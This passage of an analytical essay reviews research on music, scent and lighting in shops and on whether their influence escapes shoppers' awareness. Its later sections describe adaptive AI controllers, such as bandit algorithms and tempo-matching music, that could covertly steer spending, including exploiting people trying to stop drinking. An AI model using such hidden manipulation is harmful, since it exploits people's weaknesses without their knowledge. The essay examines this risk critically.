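Ahlbom and colleagues suggest that people are more tired on weekdays, and that music lifts their mood and makes them less careful about what they buy. To test this, they asked 600 Americans to imagine shopping on a weekday or at the weekend while choosing from a list of groceries. Those who imagined a weekday felt better with music than without it (4.31 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale). Among those who imagined a weekend, the difference was not significant. This supports the explanation, although imagining a weekday is a poor substitute for actually being tired. The supermarket managers they interviewed had expected music to work better at weekends.

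A follow-up experiment in one of the stores makes the size of the effect harder to believe. Weekday shoppers there spent an average of $23.31 with music and $14.96 without it, a difference of 56%. Supermarkets have had loudspeakers for decades, and they would surely have noticed if music increased weekday sales by half. The 10% figure is more plausible, but the gap between the two suggests that spending varied a lot for reasons other than music.

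Inklebarger (2023), in *Is in-store music helping or hurting sales?*, reports that one of the researchers, Jens Nordfält, co-owns a supermarket included in the research. A shop owner has good reason to want accurate results, and has less interest in a favourable result than a company that sells music to shops, so his ownership is less worrying than it may sound.

Cansler (2017) describes a five-month trial in 16 restaurants that involved such a company, Soundtrack Your Brand, and used its music streaming platform. The headline result was that a mix of songs chosen to fit the restaurants' brand could raise sales by more than 9%. Random popular music reduced sales by more than 4% compared with silence. Poppius and Rudholm report what is probably the same experiment, also in 16 fast-food restaurants over five months, but emphasise that familiar music reduced revenue by more than 4%. They suggest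 that familiar songs distract people from buying. Both accounts may be accurate, but the 9% increase is more useful for advertising a music service.

### Chocolate in a bookshop and citrus in a mall

In 2013, Lieve Doucé and colleagues released a chocolate scent in a Belgian bookshop on some days of a ten-day trial. Total sales were 5.07% higher on the scented days. Sales of romances and cookery books, which they considered a good fit for chocolate, rose by 40%, and sales of history books and thrillers by 22%. They reported no measure of uncertainty for these increases. The figures are also odd, because if all four kinds of book sold at least 22% more, sales in the rest of the shop must have risen very little or fallen for the total to rise by only 5%.

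McGrath and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small Canadian bookshop with a café. They tossed a coin each day for 31 days to decide whether to release the scent, and did not tell the staff or the customers. After adjusting for the day of the week and the trend over time, they estimated that the scent raised daily sales by 2.70 Canadian dollars, or about 0.5% of the usual $593.50. The standard error was $41.70, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13% to +14%.

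The replication by McGrath and colleagues found no evidence that the scent works, but its result is compatible with the 5% rise in Belgium. Before adjustment, its estimate was a rise of 6.4%, slightly more than the original. Sales varied so much from day to day that the study would have needed about 480 days for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% effect. The Belgian shop had more customers and probably steadier sales, but ten days is still very few.

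The café also complicates the result, because it already filled the shop with pleasant smells and adding a chocolate scent may have made little difference. The null result therefore doesn't rule out an effect in a bookshop without a café.

A trial in a shopping mall shows how an experiment's design can create an apparent effect. Teller and Dennis (2011), in *The Effect of Ambient Scent on Consumers’ Perception, Emotions and Behaviour*, interviewed shoppers as they arrived and again before they left. The mall had no added scent in the first week (136 shoppers) and a spicy citrus scent in the second (176 shoppers). They analysed the same data in three ways to imitate designs other researchers had used.

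Teller and Dennis found no benefit from the scent when they compared how much each person's answers changed during the visit. When they compared only the answers people gave on leaving, shoppers in the scented week were more aroused and gave better ratings to the mall's shops, staff and range of products. But those shoppers had already given higher ratings on several of these measures when they arrived. None of the three analyses showed an increase in spending or time in the mall, and in two of them the scent was associated with fewer shop visits.

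Most earlier researchers had not measured people on arrival, so their results could reflect differences that existed from the start. But the stricter analysis could have missed part of any real effect. The first interview took place in the entrance area, and the scent was in the mall's common areas. If people could already smell it during that interview, subtracting their first answers would remove some of its effect. The trial also compared one week with another, so anything else that changed between them could have hidden an effect or produced one. Earlier positive results are therefore less reliable than they looked, but the trial does not show that scent has no effect.

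### Thousands of customers but only a few shops

The 150,000 customers in Stockholm are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone in a shop at the same time hears the same music and shares the same weather, special offers and queues. If it rains on a day with music, thousands of shopping trips change together. The researchers vary the music by day or by store but count customers as if each had received a separate treatment, which statisticians call a unit-of-analysis problem.

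A standard formula gives the number of independent customers that a sample is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of customers, m is the number of customers per store-day (one store on one day), and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in spending that comes from differences between store-days. Three stores open every day for three weeks give 63 store-days, with about 2,400 customers each. Suppose each store played one kind of music all day and ρ is only 0.01, so that 99% of the variation is between individual customers. The 150,000 customers then provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones, and the margin of error is five times as wide as it would be if all 150,000 were independent.

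Even 6,000 would be a respectable number, but it would be split across weekdays, weekends and three music conditions. There were only 36 store-days from Monday to Thursday, or about 12 per condition if the researchers divided them equally. A few unusually good days could noticeably change the results.

A longer trial only partly makes up for having few stores. Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of employees' opportunities to influence in-store music on sales*, studied eight fashion stores in Stockholm for 56 weeks and collected 4,626 observations. Employees in randomly chosen stores could influence the music through an app. Sales in these stores fell by 6%, perhaps because the staff often changed songs and preferred intense ones. But if a competitor had opened next to one of the eight stores, hundreds of observations would have changed for a reason unrelated to the music.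 Comparing each store with its own earlier sales, which the researchers had for 22 weeks, accounts for permanent differences between stores but not for a change like this.

Researchers can reduce the problem by switching the music often within each store, so that each condition includes good and bad days, and by calculating uncertainty from stores or store-days. Krywuczky and colleagues did the second, with only 140 observations in their main analysis, one for each store. Their wide confidence interval reflects what a music trial can show more accurately than a narrow one based on every customer would have.

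The conditions also matter. *An upbeat crowd* (2017) analysed more than 40,000 shopping baskets from six European stores and found that fast music strongly increased spending when the stores were crowded. Six stores is again a small number, but if the finding is right, slow music could be better for sales on a quiet morning and fast music on a busy afternoon. A trial that averages over the whole day might then find no effect of tempo.

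### What a 1% change is worth

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of about 1% on sales. An effect that small would hardly matter to most shoppers but could still be valuable to a retail chain.

In the follow-up experiment in Stockholm supermarkets, weekday shoppers spent about $15 each when no music played. A 1% increase would add 15 cents per visit. Someone who shops twice a week would spend about $16 more a year and get some extra groceries for it. If the three stores kept up their 150,000 visits every three weeks, they would have 2.6 million visits a year, and the extra 15 cents would bring in $390,000, or $130,000 per store. The University of Bath puts the cost of a sound system at about £12,000. Only part of the extra revenue is profit, but the system would probably pay for itself within a year. A chain of 500 similar stores would take in an extra $65 million a year.

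If spending per visit has a standard deviation of $15, an extra 15 cents is a d of only 0.01, which would be almost impossible to detect in a single shop. The number of days a trial needs rises with the square of the precision. The Canadian bookshop needed about 480 days to detect a 5% effect, so it would need 25 times as many, or about 33 years, to detect a 1% effect. A chain that can vary the music in hundreds of stores could detect such small effects much sooner.

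An average of 15 cents could also mean that 99 shoppers in 100 buy what they would have bought anyway and the other one buys a $15 bottle of whisky. The sales figures would be the same as if everyone had spent 15 cents more, but the bottle could matter a great deal if that person is trying to stop drinking.

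## Which effects work without notice or reflection

A shopper who is trying to stop drinking might put the whisky back if they knew that the music had made them pick it up. Marketers and journalists often say that music and scent work "unconsciously", which suggests that the shopper can't notice the influence and resist it. But "unconsciously" can mean several things, and people often use evidence for one meaning to support another.

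### Three ways to be unaware

At least three claims go by the same name:

- The person does not perceive the cue. For example, a scent is too faint to smell.
- The person perceives the cue but not its influence. They hear the music without realising that it affects what they buy.
- The person knows about the influence and still can't correct for it. They know that dim light makes them order more dessert, try to allow for it, and order more anyway.

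A cue is subliminal only if people can't perceive it. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) also distinguishes between not noticing a cue and not knowing how one uses it. A diner may not notice where a dish sits on the menu, even though its position affects what they order. A doctor may see every feature of a mammogram but be wrong about how she combines them into a diagnosis.

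Researchers can test whether people perceive a scent by releasing it at some moments and clean air at others, then asking them to guess which is which. If their guesses are no better than chance over many attempts, and the scent still changes what they do, they are responding to something they can't smell. Asking people whether they noticed anything isn't enough to show this, because they fail to mention many things they perceived.

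To show that people miss an influence, researchers need an experiment in which the influence exists and a question that would detect awareness of it if people had any. Newell and Shanks give four criteria for such a question. It should be reliable, so that the answer doesn't depend on a wish to look sensible. It should be relevant, meaning that it is about whatever drove the choice. It should come immediately, before people forget. It should also be sensitive, for example because people see the same cues again or can answer on a scale.

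To show that people can't correct for an influence they know about, researchers have to tell only some participants about it and compare how much the cue affects each group. Even if the effect persists among those who were told, they may be able to correct for it but not want to. For example, a shopper who learns that accordion music makes French wine more tempting may not resist because they enjoy being tempted.

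### French and German music at a wine display

The best-known evidence is the real experiment behind case B. North, Hargreaves and McKendrick, three psychologists at the University of Leicester, first reported it in *Nature* in 1997 and gave a fuller account in *The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (1999). For two weeks, they displayed French and German wines in a British supermarket and played stereotypically French or German music from the display on alternate days.

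Browne (1997), in *Chardonnay Chauvinism*, describes the music as French accordion tunes and German beer-cellar songs. There were four wines from each country, marked with national flags and matched for price and dryness. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the positions of the wines, so that a better spot on the shelf could not explain the result. The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the number of bottles sold:

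| Music | French bottles | German bottles | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

The Decision Lab's *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%* swaps the 8 and the 12. That would make French wine's shares 77% and 27%, which hardly changes the result.

The difference of 48 percentage points corresponds to an r of about 0.49, nearly four times the average that Roschk and colleagues calculated for music. Treating each bottle as an independent choice gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 67 points. But that interval is probably too narrow, because customers on the same day heard the same music and each kind of music played on only about seven days. Spence (2020), in *Wine psychology*, warns that this much-cited finding rests on 82 bottles. It also comes from one display in one shop, and when other researchers observed visitors'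 choices in a wine store, national music had no significant effect.

A larger laboratory experiment suggests a more modest effect, of about eight percentage points. In *The Effects of Ethnically Congruent Music on Eye Movements and Food Choice*, Peng-Li, Chan and colleagues (2020) played either a Chinese zither or a jazz guitar to 199 students in China and Denmark and asked them to choose dishes from 20 short menus. The Chinese students chose Eastern food 55% of the time with the Eastern music and 48% with the Western. The Danish students chose Western food 57% of the time with the Western music and 48% with the Eastern. The result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated about 1,900 choices in each country as independent when fewer than 100 people had made them.

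The supermarket display also made it easier for music to influence choices, since the wines were so well matched that buyers had few other reasons to pick one over another. North told The Independent that music would not affect someone who came in for a particular wine. Peng-Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Asian participants chose Malaysian food over Western food whatever music was playing.

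After buying their wine, 44 people, about half of the buyers, agreed to answer the researchers' questions. According to The Decision Lab, the researchers first asked why they had chosen that wine. They later asked whether the buyers usually preferred French or German wine, how much the music had made them think of France or Germany, and finally whether it had influenced their choice. One of the 44 (2%) mentioned the music without prompting. Six said yes to the final question, and 38 (86%) said no.

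Most of them said that the music had made them think of the country in question, so they had heard it. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless wrote that the finding lent "new legitimacy to the largely discredited concept of subliminal advertising". Accordion music playing audibly from a wine rack is not subliminal. At most, the experiment shows that people were unaware of the music's influence.

Most of the 86% who said the music had not influenced them may have been right. Suppose that 60% of the bottles sold would have been French without music. French music then raised that share by 23 points and German music lowered it by 25, so each changed the choice of roughly a quarter of buyers, or about 11 of the 44 overall. Any other starting point between 35% and 83% gives almost the same number, though it would be higher if the music also pushed some people toward the other country's wine. If the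 six people who said the music had influenced them were right, as few as five others could have been influenced without realizing it.

If the real effect is closer to the eight points in the laboratory, the music would have changed the choices of only about two of the 44 shoppers, fewer than the six who credited it. The experiment makes it plausible that some shoppers were influenced without noticing, but it can't show how many.

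### An unnoticed scent on German trains

*Short- and Long-Term Effects of Nonconsciously Processed Ambient Scents in a Servicescape* (Girard, Lichters and colleagues, 2019) reports two field experiments with a major German railway company, in which passengers apparently didn't notice the cue, a pleasant scent. In the first, the scent improved passengers' opinions of the service. In the second, which tracked passengers over four months, the improvement continued after the scent was removed.

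Marko Sarstedt, one of the researchers, describes the work in a column hosted by the German marketing association BVMC. The researchers released a scent of jasmine, violet and melon through the ventilation. More than 700 passengers took part. Their ratings of the service stayed higher while the scent was in use and were still higher two weeks after it had gone. When the researchers questioned passengers at the end, none had noticed the scent. Sarstedt thinks the effect lasted because people don't get used to something they never noticed.

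That explanation is possible, but there could be others for an effect that outlasted the scent by two weeks. The passengers may have formed a good impression of the trains and kept it, or something other than the scent may have raised the ratings. They also rated a service they had already paid for, so the result doesn't show that an unnoticed scent makes people buy anything.

Passengers who don't mention a scent may still be able to smell it. Collin, Dupuy and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of ambient scent on olfactory comfort*, asked 70 passengers on a scented tram in Montpellier whether they had noticed anything special. Only 24 mentioned the scent. The other 46, about two thirds of the final sample, could all smell it once the interviewer told them it was there, because the interviewer ended the survey with anyone who couldn't. The scent on the German trains was probably fainter,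 but a guessing test would have been a better way to find out whether it was too faint to detect.

Collin and colleagues add that the scent on the trains may have worked by covering up bad smells, a possibility that Girard and colleagues raise themselves. In that case, passengers might have noticed that the carriage smelled less unpleasant and given it a better rating for that reason. They would have known what they liked about the journey even though they hadn't noticed the added scent.

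### Lights that led people to the stairs

Researchers can compare what people say with a record of what they did. In *Ambient influence*, Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010) describe installing twinkling lights in an office building to lure people from the lift to the stairs, along with abstract displays of how many people were using each. Their logs showed a significant change in behaviour, even though people said they weren't aware of changing.

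The logs are better evidence than memory, because someone who takes the stairs three times a week instead of twice may not notice the change, let alone its cause. But the logs combine everyone in the building, so they can't show that any one person's answer is wrong. If the installation led one person in ten to take the stairs, the other nine would be right to say it hadn't affected them.

It also isn't clear that the installation bypassed reflection. The researchers meant it to encourage people to think about their choice as they made it, and some may have done so and later forgotten. Because the building was new, people may have been changing their routes anyway. Rogers and colleagues call their findings mixed and leave open whether the displays worked consciously or unconsciously.

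### How much a denial proves

Newell and Shanks think psychologists have been far too quick to infer unconscious influence when people deny that something influenced them. They reviewed several areas of research on decisions and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences significantly affect the decisions people make.

They criticize a famous 1970s experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings, and tended to pick the one furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, people talked about quality and denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't know the causes of their own behaviour.

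But people usually looked at the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the one before. If they followed the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the previous one", they would end up preferring the final pair, since all the pairs were the same. They would be choosing by quality, and position would matter only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views four flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that Thursday influenced her unconsciously.

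The same argument applies to the wine. If the music makes a shopper think of France, and the shopper says they fancied something French, they are correctly reporting the immediate cause of their choice. The music is a more distant cause.

Some evidence suggests that music can affect choices without people noticing or reflecting on it. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, 120 Scottish students read a menu of 30 American, Chinese and Indian dishes while hearing music from one of those countries or no music. The music affected which dishes they remembered as well as which they ordered, so a student who heard the Beach Boys and ordered a hamburger could truthfully say that it was the first thing that came to mind.

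People may also deny an influence because they have no way to detect it. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, repeat an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth about a couple having a romantic dinner. An experimenter who has watched many couples in bright and dim rooms may know that the lighting affects how they behave. The couple have seen only one level of light that evening, so they have nothing to compare it with. Almost every ambient cue lacks a comparison in this way. A shopper who hears slow music throughout a supermarket trip can't know how fast they would have walked without it.

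People sometimes show awareness of a cue only when researchers ask better questions. In an experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, people read sentences containing words associated with old age, and then walked more slowly down a corridor. Only one of 19 people showed any awareness of the connection with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues later asked people to choose among four pictures, one of them of an elderly person. People who had read the words about old age picked that picture significantly more often than those who hadn't. But Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect on walking speed, as did two other teams, so there may have been no influence on walking speed for people to notice.

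Other psychologists accepted much of this criticism but thought Newell and Shanks had gone too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but said the review understated the amount of evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) rejected the idea of an "intelligent" unconscious, but not the possibility of simpler unconscious influences. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, pointed out that people can accurately report knowledge that did not cause their decision. Shanks and Newell conceded that this is hard to rule out, since people may work out an explanation afterwards.

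The most relevant reply for ambient cues is Helzer and Dunning's (2014) *Context, as well as inputs, shape decisions*. They argue that people may know which considerations they used but not how the context changed the weight they gave to each. A wine buyer might correctly say that they considered the price and the country, but not know that the country would have mattered less to them if no accordion music had been playing.

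I would not expect a better questionnaire to settle this disagreement, because the two sides are partly answering different questions.

Newell and Shanks ask whether the decision itself was unconscious, and they make a good case that it often isn't. But a person can make a reflective choice without knowing where one of their reasons came from. With shop music, the concern is whether the shopper realised that the music had made them think of France.

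More recent work suggests that people understand their choices better than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In the five studies in *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, participants made choices and explained how they had made them, often very accurately. They were more accurate than informed observers, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. But people can know how they traded off price against quality without knowing how the lighting affected their choice. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues note in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* that researchers often presume that biases operate outside awareness but have surprisingly rarely tested this.

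### Subliminal cues

The popular fear of subliminal advertising goes back to a hoax. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to see. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. He never produced the data, and in 1962 he admitted he had collected too little to be meaningful.

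Later laboratory experiments have found narrower effects. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand during a computer task. Participants were more likely to choose that brand afterwards, but only if they were already thirsty. The flashes seem to have affected which drink people picked, but there is no sign that they made anyone want a drink.

In 2009, Jaap Ham, Cees Midden and Femke Beute tested feedback closer to what a household device might give. Participants guessed which of three appliances used the least energy, and a smiling or sad face indicated whether they were right. Some saw the face for 150 milliseconds and others for only 25, which the researchers considered too short to perceive consciously. Both groups later judged the appliances' energy use more accurately than people who had seen no faces.

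In 2007, Wen Li and colleagues published the most relevant experiment on scent. They asked people to sniff bottles containing extremely faint smells, some pleasant and some not, and then to rate faces. The smells affected the ratings only among people who couldn't detect them. Shanks and Newell have a general objection to sorting people by awareness after the fact, because some people who can smell a faint scent will do badly on a detection test by chance and be counted as unaware. Sniffing a bottle is also very different from smelling a scent in a shop.

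Shanks and Newell accept that a few careful experiments seem to demonstrate subliminal effects, but these effects appear over tens of milliseconds, and most research on subliminal influences on decisions uses much weaker methods. There is little reason to think a shop could raise its sales much with a cue nobody can perceive, especially when audible music has only modest effects.

### When someone points out the cue

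If a good mood leads people to overrate a sofa because they mistake the mood for a fact about the sofa, telling them where the mood came from should reduce the error. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this idea in 1983 by telephoning students on sunny and rainy days and asking how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Presumably the question reminded them that the rain, rather than their lives, might be making them gloomy.

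The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, and later research has cast doubt on its result. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and satisfaction with life. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine attempts to find effects of mood on such answers, and mostly found small effects or none. If the weather doesn't affect people's answers, asking about it can't remove an effect. People may still be able to discount a mood once they know its source, but this experiment is no longer strong evidence that they can.

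A 1993 experiment by Gerald Gorn, Marvin Goldberg and Kunal Basu is a better test here. People who had heard pleasant music rated a pair of loudspeakers more highly than people who had heard unpleasant music. The difference disappeared when the researchers made people aware that the music was the source of their feelings. This is close to disclosing background music, though the experiment took place in a laboratory and measured opinions rather than purchases.

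Scent may be harder to discount when it suits the product. Innovations Report's *Scents as seducers* summarises experiments at Ghent University in which a pleasant scent improved people's opinions of a product. When people weren't very involved in the purchase, even a mismatched scent helped. An apple that smelled of banana, for example, got a better rating. The psychologist Anick Bosmans recommended awareness and involvement as a defence. In experiments she published in 2006, people tended to correct for a mismatched scent when its influence became obvious, but a scent that fitted the product kept affecting their judgement. Perhaps people judging orange juice don't think of the smell of oranges as a bias.

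The tram passengers in Montpellier show that a scent can please people who have had the chance to learn about it. The operator had announced the scent on the internet, in newspapers and on television. Passengers on the scented tram rated the pleasantness of the smell 7.0 out of 10, against 5.3 for the ordinary air on other trams. But the researchers collected the two sets of ratings more than a year apart and excluded people who couldn't smell the scent. They also didn't test a scented tram without an announcement, so they couldn't tell whether the announcement made a difference. Arthur Dupuy, one of the researchers, shares his name with the company that designed the scent.

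A cue that people notice may still work without much thought. In 2010 Ham and Midden tested this with light by asking people to set the heating in a simulated house. Some saw their energy use as a number, while others saw a lamp that turned greener when they used less and redder when they used more. People with the lamp saved more energy. Doing a second mental task at the same time slowed down the people who saw the number, but not those who saw the lamp.

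The lamp worked with little effort from people, even though it was in plain view and its colours had an obvious meaning. A traffic light works in much the same way. An influence that needs very little reflection therefore doesn't have to depend on people being unaware of it, and telling them about it would not necessarily weaken it.

Most of the direct research on disclosure concerns defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had an answer already selected, favouring either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced people's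 answers despite the disclosure.

Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same in 2018 with real money. Participants could contribute to climate protection, and a default amount increased what they gave. Telling them that the default might influence them, explaining its purpose, or doing both did not significantly reduce its effect.

A warning might affect defaults differently from ambient cues such as slow music. A default still saves effort after someone has pointed it out, and people may still take it as a recommendation. Slow music isn't a recommendation, and a shopper who learns about its effect might just walk faster. However, people can easily correct a default by ticking another box, whereas someone who knows that the music has affected them may not know by how much.

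Warnings seem to weaken some hidden influences. Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues reported in 2013 that flashing the name of a drink no longer affected people's choice if the researchers warned them about it before or after. The psychologist Eric Uhlmann cites experiments in which becoming aware of an inconspicuous cue weakened or even reversed its effect. Shanks and Newell reply that this doesn't prove the cue had worked unconsciously, since awareness could change its effect for other reasons. The reason may not matter much, though, to a shopper who wants to resist.

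Researchers have tested something like disclosure for music and scent in laboratories, but no one appears to have published an experiment in a working shop that varied the music, scent or light, put up a notice about it on randomly chosen days, and recorded what people bought. For ordinary changes in room lighting, even laboratory evidence on disclosure seems to be missing. In the closest experiment, people in dim rooms made healthier choices after a prompt to be alert, but the prompt did not explain the light's effect.

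The shop experiment would have to be large. If music has its average effect, a d of 0.26, a simple comparison of music with silence needs about 460 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether a notice removes the effect needs about 1,900, because it compares two uncertain differences. If the notice only halves the effect, the test needs about 7,400. These figures assume that shoppers are independent of one another, which they wouldn't be in a real trial, so it would need more people.

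### Which claim fits which cue

People plausibly notice most music and light but miss some of the influence these cues have on them. A faint scent is the cue they are most likely to miss altogether. The claim that people can't correct for an influence they know about has the least support, mainly because few researchers have tested it.

| Cue | Do people perceive it? | Do they notice its influence? | Does the effect survive disclosure? |
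|---|---|---|---|
| Slow music (case A) | Yes, if they pay attention | Probably not always, since they have nothing to compare it with | Unknown |
| French or German music (case B) | Yes | Some buyers probably missed it | Unknown |
| Pleasant music that lifts mood | Yes | Often not, on the mood account | Probably not, from one laboratory experiment |
| Faint scent | Passengers reported nothing, but may have been able to smell it | Unlikely if they missed the scent | Unknown |
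| Noticeable scent | Often only after someone mentions it | Unclear | Perhaps, if it fits the product |
| Dim or bright room light | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| Lights leading to the stairs | Almost certainly | People said they had not changed, and many may have been right | Unknown |
| Words flashed on a screen | No, if the timing is right | No | Probably not, from experiments with warnings |

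## What an AI controller adds to a fixed cue

A supermarket that plays slow music all day plays it regardless of how tired the shoppers are or how crowded the shop is. An adaptive controller can adjust the music as the shoppers change and check sales each time. The benefit of adapting depends on how much people's responses differ and how quickly the controller can learn those differences.

### The control loop

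In case C, where a store system uses light and scent to raise spending, the system would repeat four steps:

1. Sensors estimate who is in the shop and what state they are in. A camera might count people and guess their ages, and a microphone might measure the noise.
2. The system chooses a cue, such as dimmer light near the wine.
3. It measures an outcome, such as takings at the till or time spent in the aisle.
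4. It updates its estimate of how well that cue works in those conditions, and uses the new estimate the next time it has to choose.

The owner sets the goal, which is the outcome the system is meant to increase. The rest of the loop is the same whatever the goal is. The same lamps and sensors could be used to improve comfort, shorten queues or sell more whisky, and a shopper couldn't tell which by looking at them.

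*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares a loop like this to a thermostat, with a person in place of the house. The comparison fits the feedback, but whoever builds a thermostat already knows that heaters warm houses. Nobody knows in advance whether dim light will sell wine, and the shop experiments are too inconsistent to help much, so the store system has to experiment on the shoppers.

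### Choosing the music with a bandit algorithm

A bandit algorithm is a simple way to experiment and use the results at the same time. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to decide how often to play the one that has paid best so far and how often to try the others.

Suppose a store has a slow playlist and a fast one, and picks one each morning. On nine days in ten, the algorithm picks the playlist with the higher average takings so far. On the tenth, it picks at random. At closing time it updates the average for the playlist it used:

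new average = old average + (today's takings − old average) / n

Here n is the number of days that playlist has played, including today. Suppose the fast playlist averages $20,100 and the slow one has averaged $20,000 over four days. The algorithm then randomly picks the slow playlist for a fifth day, and the store takes in $21,000. The slow average rises by $1,000 / 5 to $20,200, so the algorithm now ranks slow music higher.

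One good Saturday could raise the average for slow music by luck. If fast music is really better, the slow average will probably fall again with more days of data. The random picks guard against the opposite mistake, where the algorithm never retries a playlist after one bad day.

A more refined version, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for each playlist instead of a single average. Each morning it draws a random value from each range and plays the playlist with the higher value. A playlist with little data has a wide range, so it still gets played sometimes. A contextual bandit also uses information about the circumstances, such as the hour or the size of the crowd.

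Companies already use bandits with spending as the goal. *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that chose which products to recommend to pharmacies in app messages and scored each choice by how much the pharmacy spent over the following week. *Adaptive Behavioral AI* (2024) describes a similar system that used Thompson sampling. App messages aren't ambient cues, but the algorithm would work the same way if it were choosing scents.

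A bandit algorithm can choose a cue without any model of why it works, so it can exploit a weakness that nobody intended it to find. If dim light on Friday evenings increases whisky sales mainly among people who are trying to stop drinking, the algorithm records only the increase in revenue.

### How quickly the system could learn

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d between two options, at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs this many observations per option:

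n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. The table compares a chain of 500 supermarkets with a household that makes two purchases a week through its home assistant.

| True difference (d) | Observations per option | Time for one household | Time for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
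| 0.5 | 63 | 1.2 years | Under a day |
| 0.26 (average for music) | 232 | 4.5 years | Under a day |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 30 years | Under a day |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 3,000 years | About a week |

The figures for the chain use the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for the Stockholm supermarkets. Each store has 2,400 customers a day, and differences between store-days account for 1% of the variation in spending. Each store-day then provides about as much information as 96 independent customers. If the share is 5%, the chain would need about a month instead of a week. It would also have to switch the music from day to day within each store. Krywuczky and colleagues kept each store on one tempo throughout, which is probably partly why their estimate was so imprecise.

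In the earlier supermarket example, a d of 0.01 corresponded to 15 cents per visit, about 1% of what a shopper spends. A chain could therefore detect effects within weeks that the published trials were far too small to find. It would have no obligation to tell anyone, so it might soon know much more about shop music than researchers or customers do.

The household figures are a little too reassuring because they require an 80% chance of statistical significance. That is a scientist's standard, and a seller can profit from a guess. Suppose a household spends slightly more per purchase under dim light than under bright light (d = 0.1), and after a year it has made 52 purchases under each. The chance that dim light has the higher average is about 70%. If purchases have a standard deviation of $15, choosing the right light 70% of the time instead of 50% is worth about 30 cents a purchase, a small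 gain that costs the seller almost nothing.

### One person or everyone

Everyone in a supermarket aisle hears the same music, so a store system can only tailor the music to the mix of people present, but even that could increase sales. Suppose sales are 3% higher with slow music than with fast music on quiet mornings and 3% lower on busy afternoons, and that total sales are the same in both periods. With a controller that played slow music in the morning and fast music in the afternoon, the store would sell about 1.5% more than with either playlist alone.

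Differences in how people respond to the cues limit how much the controller can gain. If everybody responds best to the same playlist, a manager who happens to choose it does as well as the controller. If no playlist affects sales, switching between them won't either.

A system can tailor a living-room lamp to one person, but one person supplies very little data. It can learn quickly only if that person responds unusually strongly. With an effect size (d) of 1, it needs about 16 purchases under each of two lights, which takes four months at two purchases a week. Adding more options makes learning harder. Five light levels, four scents and ten playlists give 200 combinations, and a household could never test them all properly, although software can apply what it learns about one combination to similar ones.

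The company behind the assistant can get round this by pooling data. If it has a million customers, it can soon learn that dimming works on people who shop late at night, and then use dimming on a new customer who shops late. The system in case D might therefore be able to pick a plausible cue with almost no data from the person it is trying to influence.

### Music that follows a person's steps

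Some of the best evidence about cues that respond to people comes from walking and running. *Encouraging Spontaneous Synchronisation with D-Jogger* (Moens, Muller and colleagues, 2014) describes a music player that detects footfalls and adjusts the song to them. Slightly more steps fell on the beat than with a random playlist when the player matched only the tempo, and many more did when it also started each song exactly on a footfall.

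Part of that increase comes from the machine, because step and beat will coincide more often if the music adjusts to the walker's steps, even if the walker changes nothing. *Spontaneous Entrainment of Running Cadence to Music Tempo* (Van Dyck, Moens and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by checking whether runners followed the music. Sixteen people ran one lap in silence while sensors measured their step rate, then a lap with music at exactly that rate. For the next two laps, the system kept the tempo the same or changed it by up to 3% in either direction, which is less than the change of about 4% that people can typically notice. The runners' step rate shifted with the music, although nobody had told them the purpose of the experiment.

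A fixed playlist can't do this, since it can't start from each person's own pace. A system that first matches someone's pace and then leads them can keep each change too small to notice. However, the runners wore headphones and heard songs they had rated as good to run to, which is very different from pushing a trolley around a supermarket. The study also used tempo changes chosen in advance, so the system was not learning what worked, and it measured step rate rather than spending.

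Learning systems have steered people's choices in laboratory experiments, though through rewards rather than surroundings. *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes three experiments in which software learned from people's responses in simple games and then steered them towards particular actions. The agency calls the situations "limited and unrealistic". The later *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to detect this kind of covert steering by auditing systems that control rewards.

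### Light and scent in a self-driving car

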